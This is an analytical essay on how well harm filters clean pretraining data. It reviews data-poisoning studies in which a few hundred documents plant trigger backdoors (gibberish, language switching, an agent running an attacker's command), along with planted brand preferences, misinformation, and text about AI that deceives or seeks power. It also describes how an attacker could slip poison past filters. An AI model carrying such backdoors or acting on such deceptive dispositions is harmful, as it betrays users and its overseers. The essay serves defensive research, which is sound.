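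Suppose a share *p* of the kept documents is harmful and the developer labels *n* of the kept documents. When *p* is small, the standard error of the estimate is about √(*p*/*n*). Wei and colleagues aim for an estimate within 20% of the true value with 95% confidence, which requires 1.96 × √(*p*/*n*) = 0.2 × *p*. Solving for *n* gives about 96/*p* documents.

In the example corpus, about one kept document in 49,000 is harmful, so the developer needs about 4.7 million labels to estimate how many harmful documents the filter missed. At a minute per label, that is forty years of full-time work. Estimating precision just as closely takes about 1,000 labels.

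A smaller sample will often contain no misses, which is easy to misread as success. If all 10,000 kept documents in a sample are harmless, the true rate of harmful documents among those kept could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). In the example corpus, that would mean 120,000 misses and a recall of 77%. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) makes the same point about rare false positives: with an error rate of one in a million, more than a third of random samples of a million contain no errors.

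Developers can label fewer documents by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Wei and colleagues sort the kept documents into bins with a second classifier, label a few in each bin, then spend most of the remaining labels on the bins where the results vary most. In their simulation, this reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. The estimate stays unbiased even if the second classifier is poor, because people make the final judgement, but a poor classifier reduces the labelling only slightly. If neither classifier recognises a harmful recipe written in slang, the recipe ends up in the largest and safest-looking bin, where the developer samples the smallest share of documents.

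A strong language model could label 4.7 million documents, but if it wrongly labeled one harmless document in a thousand as harmful, it would report about 4,700 false misses alongside some 96 real ones. People could check a list of that length, but it would not include the harmful documents that the model had overlooked.

The alternative is to run the filter on known harmful documents and count how many it catches. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 such examples give recall to within about 8.5 percentage points when true recall is near 85%, and warns that finding the examples may be the main difficulty. If 0.1% of documents are harmful, a developer would have to read about 100,000 random documents to find 100. Collecting them from places known to contain harmful text takes much less work, but the result then describes only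 those places, as with the word list's 98.2%.

### From documents to tokens

Document counts also have to be converted into amounts of training text, partly because documents differ in length. In the mixture that O'Brien and colleagues used for the last phase of pretraining, the average web page had about 1,220 tokens, the average Stack Exchange thread about 570 and the average academic document about 370. Wrongly removing an average web page therefore loses about as much text as wrongly removing three average academic documents.

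Scoring in chunks also makes long documents much more likely to be wrongly removed. O'Brien's classifier reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so a book of 80,000 tokens is split into ten chunks. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the book would have nearly a 10% chance of removal. A filter can therefore wrongly remove a much larger share of tokens than of documents.

A count of missed documents leaves out some harmful text because it appears in documents that are harmless overall. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French sentences in English web pages. They argue for scoring and removing individual tokens, since a document filter that caught every harmful passage would also have to discard much of the harmless text around it.

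A harmful document that the filter misses can appear in the training data several times, because developers often repeat documents they consider high quality. Minder and colleagues' corpus contains some documents two to seven times. Their pipeline scores a document once and copies the score to its duplicates, so a wrong score applies to every copy. If 36 missed documents each appeared seven times, the model would train on 252 harmful copies. The risk is probably greatest for hazardous knowledge, because quality filters favour clear, detailed technical articles.

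Replacing the removed text slightly increases the model's exposure to missed documents. Tice and colleagues replaced it by sampling again from the documents they had kept, and O'Brien and colleagues trained for slightly more than one full pass over theirs. In the example corpus, the filter removes 1.1% of documents, so refilling it this way repeats about 1.1% of the kept ones, including about 90 of the 8,200 misses. Tice's word lists removed 9.30%, so refilling raises the expected number of exposures to missed documents by about a tenth. Using new documents put through the same filter would add new misses at the same rate instead of repeating old ones.

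A developer with trillions of tokens to choose from can easily replace the five billion tokens of ordinary web pages lost in the example. Tokens from a small field such as biology are harder to replace, and the word list flagged more than half of the mostly biological papers in its test, compared with about 7.5% of harmless documents overall. Rathi and Radford also consider precision most important where training data are limited.

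AliceAI's developers measured such losses directly. They searched the web for useful factual documents and checked whether the top results were in their own data. The final training set contained 35% of them. Filters had removed another 24% from the raw corpus, and the remaining 41% had never been collected. These were mostly quality filters, but a harm filter's wrong removals add to the losses they cause.

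### Misses cluster

A filter misses more of the kinds of harmful text that its scorer handles badly, so an overall recall of 98% does not mean that it misses 2% of every kind. Mendu and colleagues report their classifier's recall for each type of toxic page and how common each type is in FineWeb, a widely used web corpus. The last column is each type's share multiplied by the proportion missed.

| Type of toxic page | Share of FineWeb pages | Recall | Misses per million pages |
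|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.3% | 0.44 | 1,680 |
| Ideological harm, such as disinformation | 0.6% | 0.57 | 2,580 |
| Sexual content | 0.9% | 0.88 | 1,080 |
| Illegal activities | 0.9% | 0.75 | 2,250 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 1.6% | 0.88 | 1,920 |

If the test-set recalls hold for FineWeb, hate and ideological harm make up about 21% of the toxic pages before filtering and about 45% of those that remain. The filter reduces the number of toxic pages, but this category's share rises because the classifier is worst at recognising it. Overall recall, which is 0.81, does not measure these differences between categories.

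Genre and source can have the same effect. The 8,200 misses in the example could be spread thinly across every topic, or they could be all the threads of one specialist forum. A model would learn far more about the forum's subject in the second case, although recall is 98% in both.

Wrong removals are also concentrated in certain kinds of documents. O'Brien and colleagues sampled each source and judged most of the removed Stack Exchange threads to be false alarms. False alarms from the web and Wikipedia were often non-technical pages about COVID-19 and other pandemics. They suspect that translation exercises caused other false alarms, because they had trained their classifier only on English.

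Language can limit a filter's recall whatever the threshold. Mendu and colleagues also studied only English text. Suppose that 5% of the harmful documents in the example corpus were in languages the scorer cannot read, and that all of them received low scores. Even if the filter caught every harmful document in English, it would miss these 20,500 documents, two and a half times the 8,200 in the original calculation.

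## Can a few hundred missed documents teach a model a behaviour?

The filter in the worked example misses 8,200 harmful documents. Whether that matters depends partly on how many documents a model needs to learn a behaviour. The best evidence comes from data poisoning experiments, in which someone adds documents to the training data to change what the model does. Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when a trigger (a rare string or context) appears in its input.

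### From a share of the corpus to a count

Researchers first measured the amount of poisoned data as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models ordinary post-training. Three of the four planted behaviours survived it: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating a private prompt after a trigger, and, with no trigger, favouring a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive. The team then tested lower shares for the gibberish behaviour alone and still found a clear effect at 0.001%.

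For a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 200 million tokens, which is a lot of text for one attacker to plant. But all of Zhang's models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant a million tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the effect depended on the share of planted text or the amount.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The team, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions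 in each corpus. They trained every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The team measured it by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and took an increase of more than 50 as a sign of visibly broken text. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

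Model size and corpus size mostly grew together in these runs, so larger models might have learned more from each document, which would have offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the data partly answer this objection, because they varied the clean text fourfold for a model of fixed size and the attack still worked. The range of corpus sizes is a more serious limit. The largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, and Reflection's training set for Beam is about 90 times larger.

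Models didn't learn the behaviour from 100 documents but did from 250, which is the closest experimental match to the step-shaped harm curve. But the experiment tested only three document counts, too few to tell a true step from a steep slope between 100 and 250.

### Other behaviours, and what clean training undoes

Souly's team also tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took a published intermediate version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, mixing in poisoned text at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on the rate.

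The exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many of them into the same batch, the group of texts used for a single update. The team suspects that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. In another test, they trained three versions of Pythia on fully poisoned batches. These versions had already seen between 35,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and all three learned the behaviour after about four poisoned batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. The number of examples needed barely changed with the amount of earlier clean text, but it was far above 250.

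Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Dataset size had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. In the formula they fitted to the results, that number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so this hundredfold increase requires only three or four more.

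The number of poisoned examples needed depended more on training settings than on the amount of clean data. At every dataset size tested, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language more than 80% of the time. Varying the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, widened that range to between 20 and 90.

Clean training after the last poisoned example weakens the behaviour. Pythia switched to German slowly less often over at least 1,700 further updates on clean text, and in one run the decline was roughly logarithmic. The speed of the decline depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, even though the attack had at first succeeded almost every time with every mixture. In the Llama experiments, enough clean fine-tuning after the poison brought the success rate close to zero. A few hundred documents at the start of training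 are therefore less dangerous than the same number spread throughout, because later examples reinforce the behaviour after it has begun to weaken.

The team also simulated safety training with examples that directly corrected the planted behaviour. This removed most or all of the language switching, but they did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training.

### Why clean text may fail to dilute a behaviour

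During pretraining a model learns what tends to follow each context. Suppose that *m* poisoned documents contain a certain context and continue with the planted behaviour, while *k* clean documents contain the same context and continue normally. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the behaviour a probability of about

*m* / (*m* + *k*).

No clean document contains an invented trigger, so *k* is zero and the probability is 1, however large the corpus. The attacker only needs *m* to be large enough for the model to learn the pattern, which would explain why the attack still needs a minimum number of documents.

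Now suppose the context is an ordinary phrase that appears in one clean document in 100,000. In the example corpus of 410 million documents, *k* is 4,100, and 250 poisoned documents give the behaviour a probability of about 6%. In a corpus forty times larger, *k* is 164,000 and the probability falls to 0.15%. The added clean text dilutes the poison in this case, so the poisoned documents' share of the corpus matters.

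The same contrast between scarce and plentiful clean data appears in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026). The paper studies how much a poisoned share *ε* of the training tokens worsens a model's predictions of clean text, rather than whether a backdoor succeeds. In language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the damage roughly followed a power of *ε*, with a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time.

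This needed an explanation, because they also proved that the exponent would generally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with *ε* around a well-defined optimum. With an exponent of 2, halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. To show how other exponents can arise, they solved a simplified regression problem exactly. Its data include rare, extreme examples, and the chance that an example is larger than *t* is *t* to the power −*q*. The learner caps the influence of any single example at a level *τ*. A higher cap keeps more of the information in the rare clean examples but also gives each poisoned example more influence.

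The best cap, and hence the exponent, depends on how much data there is per parameter:

- If data are limited, most parameters meet no poison, but a parameter that does has too little clean data to outweigh it. Leaving out constants, the damage is *τ*^(−*q*) + *ε* × *τ*². With the best cap it is proportional to *ε*^(*q*/(*q*+2)).
- If data are ample, every parameter meets plenty of both kinds, and the clean data dilute the poison. The damage is (*τ*^(−(*q*−1)) + *ε* × *τ*)², and with the best cap it is proportional to *ε*^(2−2/*q*).

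For *q* = 2 the exponent is 1/2 when data are limited and 1 when they are ample, so removing 99% of the poison cuts the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. For *q* below about 1.24, removal helps more when data are limited. The theory doesn't model triggers, so the count of 250 doesn't follow from it. It does show how clean text elsewhere in a corpus can fail to protect the places where clean text is scarce, and a trigger is an extreme case of such a place.

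Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when the user was called Michael. Trained on these alone, the model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same task with other names or none, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

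Their explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can attribute the behaviour to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. They express this in a simple regression model, where the strength of the planted behaviour is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *s* × *n*꜀)).

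*n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *s* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples at *s* = 1. *L* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ) however much clean data is added, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary.

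The experiments agree with the formula on several points. Even with 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones. The effect vanished when the team either removed the names or replaced the clean examples with general instructions on other tasks. In a test closer to the dispositions that some filters target, the team fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tasks, all under one special prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The figure rose to 15.7% when these examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest were honest answers under a normal prompt.

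Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. If the effect also occurs there, a developer who tests suspect documents by training a small model on them alone could wrongly conclude that they are harmless. A real corpus often provides the contrast missing from that test. For example, a missed forum thread appears among many harmless threads in the same format.

### A harder behaviour at the same doses

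Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder one, in which an AI agent using a computer's command line runs an attacker's command when a trigger appears. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training.

They tested two triggers, a rare string and a family of ordinary-looking strings that could occur naturally in the agent's work. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. A dash marks a combination with no reported run.

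| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Rare trigger | Ordinary trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | – |
| 0.6 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
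| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | – | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | – |
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | – | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | – |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | – |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% | 92.7% |

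The 500,000-document figure is scaled up from the 50,000 that made up 0.01%. The test is also generous because it allows 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, models learned the behaviour, and the effect was stronger in larger models. At 0.01% or below, the behaviour barely persisted in the largest model, although models trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoning with 250 documents did not teach the behaviour at any model size.

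The results between these extremes are hard to interpret. With the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three models, and neither the count, the share nor the model's size explains that order. Each figure comes from a single run. At 0.1%, where the team trained three copies of each model, the largest model's results with the rare trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. For the ordinary trigger, there are no results between 2,500 documents, which had no effect, and about 500,000, which nearly always worked in the largest model.

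Document counts are also misleading when documents differ in length. Hu's documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly's pretraining experiment, so 2,500 of Hu's contain slightly more text than 250 of Souly's. Even with 2,500 documents, the harder behaviour appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts.

Part of the difference may come from when the teams measured success. Hu and colleagues tested agents after post-training, while Souly's team tested the gibberish behaviour straight after pretraining. But the gibberish behaviour in Zhang's experiment survived post-training at 0.001%, so post-training alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that a precise command in a format that first appears in post-training takes more examples to learn than gibberish does. The way the attacker writes the documents also matters. With the ordinary trigger at 0.1%, a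 second style of document gave only 3.2% in the largest model, compared with 92.7% for the first.

### Do accidental misses work like poison?

A filter that misses 8,200 documents lets through about 33 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents that can plant a behaviour. That comparison would show that the filter had failed only if the accidental misses resembled the poisoned documents in the ways that made the poisoning work.

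Every poisoned document in these experiments pushed the model towards the same behaviour, but a filter's misses might include insults, fraud advice, weapons chemistry and stories about treacherous robots. If the 8,200 misses fell evenly into 100 kinds, each kind would have 82 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to make a model produce even gibberish. Real categories are rarely so even. If the second-largest kind were half the size of the largest, the third a third of its size, and so on, the largest would have about 1,580 documents, and six kinds would have more than 250. The size of the largest groups is therefore a better guide to this risk than the total number of misses.

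The trigger is an even bigger difference. An insult or a piece of bad advice usually appears in contexts that millions of harmless documents share, and the model learns other ways to continue from those documents. For such misses, their share of the training data matters more than their number. They might still shift a model's general behaviour, but among the backdoor experiments, only Zhang's test of false facts and product preferences measures that.

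Accidentally missed documents do resemble poison in how they are spread through training. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so missed documents appear in separate batches throughout pretraining, as most of the poisoned documents did in Souly's experiments. The model therefore has little time to forget them.

Souly's team kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while adding clean text, but a filter's misses grow in proportion to the corpus. If the corpus grows tenfold, so does the number of missed documents, while their share of the corpus stays the same. The danger therefore stays roughly the same for a behaviour that clean text dilutes. It can rise for a behaviour tied to a context that no clean document contains, because the number of misses matters there, and 300 may be harmful where 30 were probably harmless.

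Some misses resemble deliberate poisoning much more closely. A scorer gives near-copies of a document similar scores, so it tends to miss all of them or none. If a spammer posts one page on 300 sites with small changes, removing exact duplicates leaves all 300 in the corpus, and the same scoring error can let them all through. Many copies of one text may mostly teach the model to reproduce it, though, so a few hundred varied examples of the same behaviour would be more worrying.

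A single specialist forum could supply a few hundred missed documents if its members answer requests for fraud advice in slang the scorer doesn't recognise. If every thread also opens with the same unusual header, found on no other site, that header could work as a trigger even though nobody designed it as one. A user who pasted it into a prompt might then get fraud advice like the forum's.

Hu's ordinary trigger makes this more plausible, because the agents also responded to strings of the same family that had never appeared in training. In the largest model, the success rate after the first stage of post-training was 92.0% with unseen strings and 92.2% with strings from the poisoned documents. However, the poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, far more than one forum is likely to contribute.

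A language that the scorer can't read can also be a distinctive context. If that language is rare in the corpus, there is little harmless text in it to dilute the harmful documents that the filter misses.

### When someone is trying to get past the filter

A filter's recall is an average over the harmful documents that people happened to write, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who writes documents that the scorer is likely to keep. If the filter removed each planted document with 98% probability, the attacker would have to plant about 12,500 to get 250 through. If the documents score like harmless text, slightly more than 250 would be enough.

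Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. To catch documents that score like harmless ones, the developer would have to remove the harmless ones too. A harm scorer may not even be meant to find the planted text, since gibberish isn't hazardous, abusive or about AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest a filter for unpredictable text might catch the gibberish, but they expect poison in plain English to pass most filters.

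Getting documents into a corpus looks feasible. Zhang's team cites an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's text just before a snapshot. The altered text would make up as much as 0.27% of one open pretraining corpus, more than twice the highest proportion Hu's team used.

Random checks are as impractical for finding planted documents as they are for counting ordinary misses. A developer would have to read about 4.9 million documents in the example corpus for a 95% chance of seeing even one of 250 planted ones. Searching for rare strings that recur in otherwise unrelated documents needs far less reading, but it wouldn't find a trigger made of ordinary text. Hu's team considers it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

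## Do missed documents without a trigger change how a model generally behaves?

Unlike a backdoor, a general tendency such as a readiness to encourage fraud competes with all the harmless text in which people ask similar questions and get honest answers.

Suppose one document in 100 of the example corpus is a thread in which someone asks for advice, and all 8,200 missed documents are threads whose answers encourage fraud. They compete with about 4.1 million harmless threads. By the frequency formula used for backdoors, *m* / (*m* + *k*), a model asked for advice would encourage fraud about 0.2% of the time. If *r* is the missed documents' share of the corpus and *c* is the share of harmless documents with the same context, the probability is

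*r* / (*r* + *c*),

and the size of the corpus drops out. Reaching 5% would take about 216,000 missed threads.

The result depends heavily on how much harmless text shares the context, so a narrow subject can work much like a trigger. If all 8,200 missed documents promoted one obscure investment scheme that only 2,000 harmless documents discuss, the formula would give 80%.

The formula also doesn't account for models carrying tendencies from one context to another. In earlier work, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer with obsolete 19th-century bird names, and it took on a 19th-century persona on other subjects too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 obsolete names, all in replies to a user called Michael. The persona appeared in 8.1% of replies to Michael. When they added 20,000 modern bird names in replies to other users, the figure rose to 71.9%, while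 the persona stayed rare in replies to everyone else. These clean examples strengthened the triggered tendency and kept it from becoming general.

### A preference planted through web comments

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured a narrow tendency without using a trigger. They pretrained models on web text mixed with short question-and-answer comments that favoured one of two rivals (the target), such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to a new answer favouring the target than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the comments did so in 52–55% of cases.

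The team reports doses as shares of tokens, so the comment counts below are estimates, based on an average comment of 37.5 words (about 50 tokens) and about 40 training tokens per model parameter. Each cell shows the number of planted comments and the rise in preference, in percentage points, right after pretraining.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
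| 65 million | 520: +3.0 | 5,200: +9.5 | 52,000: +18.6 |
| 150 million | 1,200: +4.7 | 12,000: +16.0 | 120,000: +20.1 |
| 260 million | 2,100: +6.5 | 21,000: +15.1 | 210,000: +19.6 |
| 709 million | 5,700: +11.1 | 57,000: +17.6 | 570,000: +20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 10,400: +11.2 | 104,000: +18.7 | 1,040,000: +19.0 |

The lowest dose, close to "a few hundred documents", shifted the smallest model by only three points, measured on just 20 test questions for each pair of rivals. A shift of more than ten points required over 5,000 comments.

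The number of comments predicts the shift better than their share of the training text does. About 5,200 comments shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points. About 5,700 shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although they made up only a tenth as large a share of its training text. At a fixed share of 0.001%, the shift rose from 3.0 to 11.2 points as the models and their corpora grew.

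This result seems to conflict with the argument that the planted documents' share of the corpus matters when there is no trigger. One possible explanation is that ordinary web pages rarely compare these rivals directly, so a corpus of any size would contain little to counter the planted comments. The test also used the same chat-like format as the comments, which made the context more distinctive. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each comment, a possibility that also complicates Souly's results. Training models of one size on corpora of several sizes would distinguish between the two explanations.

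The 8,200 misses in the example corpus make up about 0.002% of its tokens, which is within the range Graf's team tested, but they probably don't all push the same preference. If they were spread evenly over 100 claims, each claim would have about 100,000 tokens, as much text as 2,000 of the planted comments. That amount moved the 260-million-parameter model by 6.5 points. Nobody has tested whether one long document has as much effect as two dozen short comments. The team's comments were 40 texts repeated many times, and natural misses would vary more.

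Text without a trigger also survives corpus processing better. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, 65% of planted claims about rivals survived, but only 6.7% of the trigger strings in another type of poison did. Rewriting might therefore protect a model from many backdoors but leave most false or one-sided claims in place.

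### Believing a false claim and acting on it

Results were similar for medical misinformation at the lowest of these shares. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues made 0.001% of a training set medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effect.

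The size of the effect also depends on whether researchers measure a model's answers to direct questions or a choice derived from a series of its answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained pretrained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 1,000 statements per false fact, eight models favoured the false capital on 95.8–100% of direct questions. The models then played a game in which they answered a series of yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick a capital. Compared with models trained on true statements, the false capital was picked only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often. Unrelated cities were also picked more often, so correct choices fell by 3.3–26.4 points.

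Their other test used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but for fire-related offences of all kinds, and had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, then had it write 36 accounts of the fires from prompts that mostly didn't mention arson. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the 36, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

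So 100 natural documents can change what a model outputs about an event without being asked. However, these passages made up 1.76% of a short, final round of training, nearly 900 times the share of missed documents in the example filter's corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training corpora and showed that further pretraining on it made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Here too, such text may make up a much smaller share of an ordinary corpus than it did of the further pretraining.

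### Removing stories about misaligned AI

Tice and colleagues studied whether a model acting as an AI assistant chooses to deceive, seek power or resist control, a much broader subject than brands or bushfires. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and varied the amount and kind of text about AI.

Their test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the team wrote synthetic documents about AIs in similar situations. They wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would generalise. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

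| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered by word list | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| The same addition, but only in the last 9% of training | 67% | 60% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus 1% about aligned AI | 4% | 4% |

Removing natural text about AI cut misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points. The removal of harmful documents can't be credited with the whole drop, because the word list also removed favourable and neutral text. It flagged every document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "transformer", which presumably includes some pages about electrical transformers, and every document that contained both a word like "robot" and a negative word like "dangerous". The team tuned the list to catch all 230 labelled documents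 about misaligned AI or hostile non-human minds while removing less than 10% of the data.

The filtered model's result therefore reflects both the benefit of correct removals and the effect of many wrong ones. If the favourable documents it wrongly removed would have improved the model's behaviour, a more precise filter would have brought the rate below 31%. But if all discussion of AI makes a model behave worse, the wrong removals helped. Training a model with only the unfavourable documents removed would show which is true.

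Part of the gap may also come from the test. Each score is an average over both orders of the two options, so a model that always chose the first would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, which pulls its score towards 50% and may make filtering look more useful than it was. Ignorance about AI is a less likely explanation, because it should have moved the filtered model's score towards 50%, but the score moved away.

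The added text gives a better idea of what extra misses might do. The team's figures imply that it added about 7.4 million documents about misaligned AIs, roughly 900 times the 8,200 misses in the example. These documents described the same situations as the test questions, but they raised misaligned choices by only six points on those questions and not at all on the held-out ones. On that evidence, a few thousand more missed stories about treacherous robots would have no measurable effect. However, the unfiltered corpus already contained a lot of such text, and the first few thousand stories in an otherwise clean corpus might matter more.

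Timing appears to matter more than quantity. The model trained on misaligned documents only in the last 9% of training made misaligned choices 67% of the time. The other model was trained on the same documents plus ten times as many earlier, but made misaligned choices 51% of the time. Tice's team can't explain this. They trained each variant once, and an unexplained 16-point gap between two runs makes the six-point rise hard to interpret.

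Text about well-behaved AIs had about six times the effect of a similar amount of text about misaligned ones. It lowered the rate from 45% to 9% even with every natural story about misaligned AI left in the corpus, and adding filtering lowered it by only another five points. For this disposition, wrongly removing a favourable document could therefore do more damage than missing an unfavourable one. The loss may be small in practice, because the team found that favourable text rarely occurs naturally.

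### Harm that remains with nothing left to miss

An experiment on image models gives a reason to be careful about blaming missed documents for the 31% misaligned choices that remained with the word-list filter. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on pools of up to 8 million captioned images, mostly varying only the number of unsafe ones. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit violence, nudity or other unsafe content, and had a classifier judge the results.

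When training used the original pool, in which 1.2% of images were unsafe, 20.6% of the generated images were unsafe. That share rose to 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, and it was still 16.6% when every flagged image was removed.

To check whether unsafe images missed by the classifier explained the rate, the team trained another model only on images that four classifiers all judged safe, which discarded a further 14.7% of the pool. The rate fell only to 13.6%. When they replaced the main pool's synthetic images with real photographs from the web, filtered by the original classifier, the rate rose to 23.1%. Four classifiers can all miss the same unsafe images, but only 1% of the images that the original classifier passed were flagged by a majority of the three additional ones. The team concludes that the model can combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. For example,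 a model that has learned to draw knives, people and red liquid separately can draw a stabbing.

Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to their results, where *p* is the percentage of unsafe training images and *q* the percentage of unsafe outputs:

*q* = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16).

On this curve, a filter that removes 90% of the unsafe images from the original pool lowers unsafe outputs from 21.9% (slightly above the measured 20.6%) to 17.3%. Removing the other 10% lowers them by only another 0.7 points. A developer who saw 17.3% and kept lowering the threshold would be removing harmless images to reduce unsafe outputs that mostly had a cause other than missed images.

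The experiment also tested whether the share of unsafe images or their number affects outputs more. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a pool of 8 million and 26.2% in a pool of 1 million. When the share was held at 1.2%, the two pool sizes gave nearly the same result. But every model trained for the same number of steps, so each image in the smaller pool was repeated about eight times as often. To check whether this repetition was responsible, the team trained a model with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share raised it by 1.6 points. This supports share as the cause, although the team did only one longer run.

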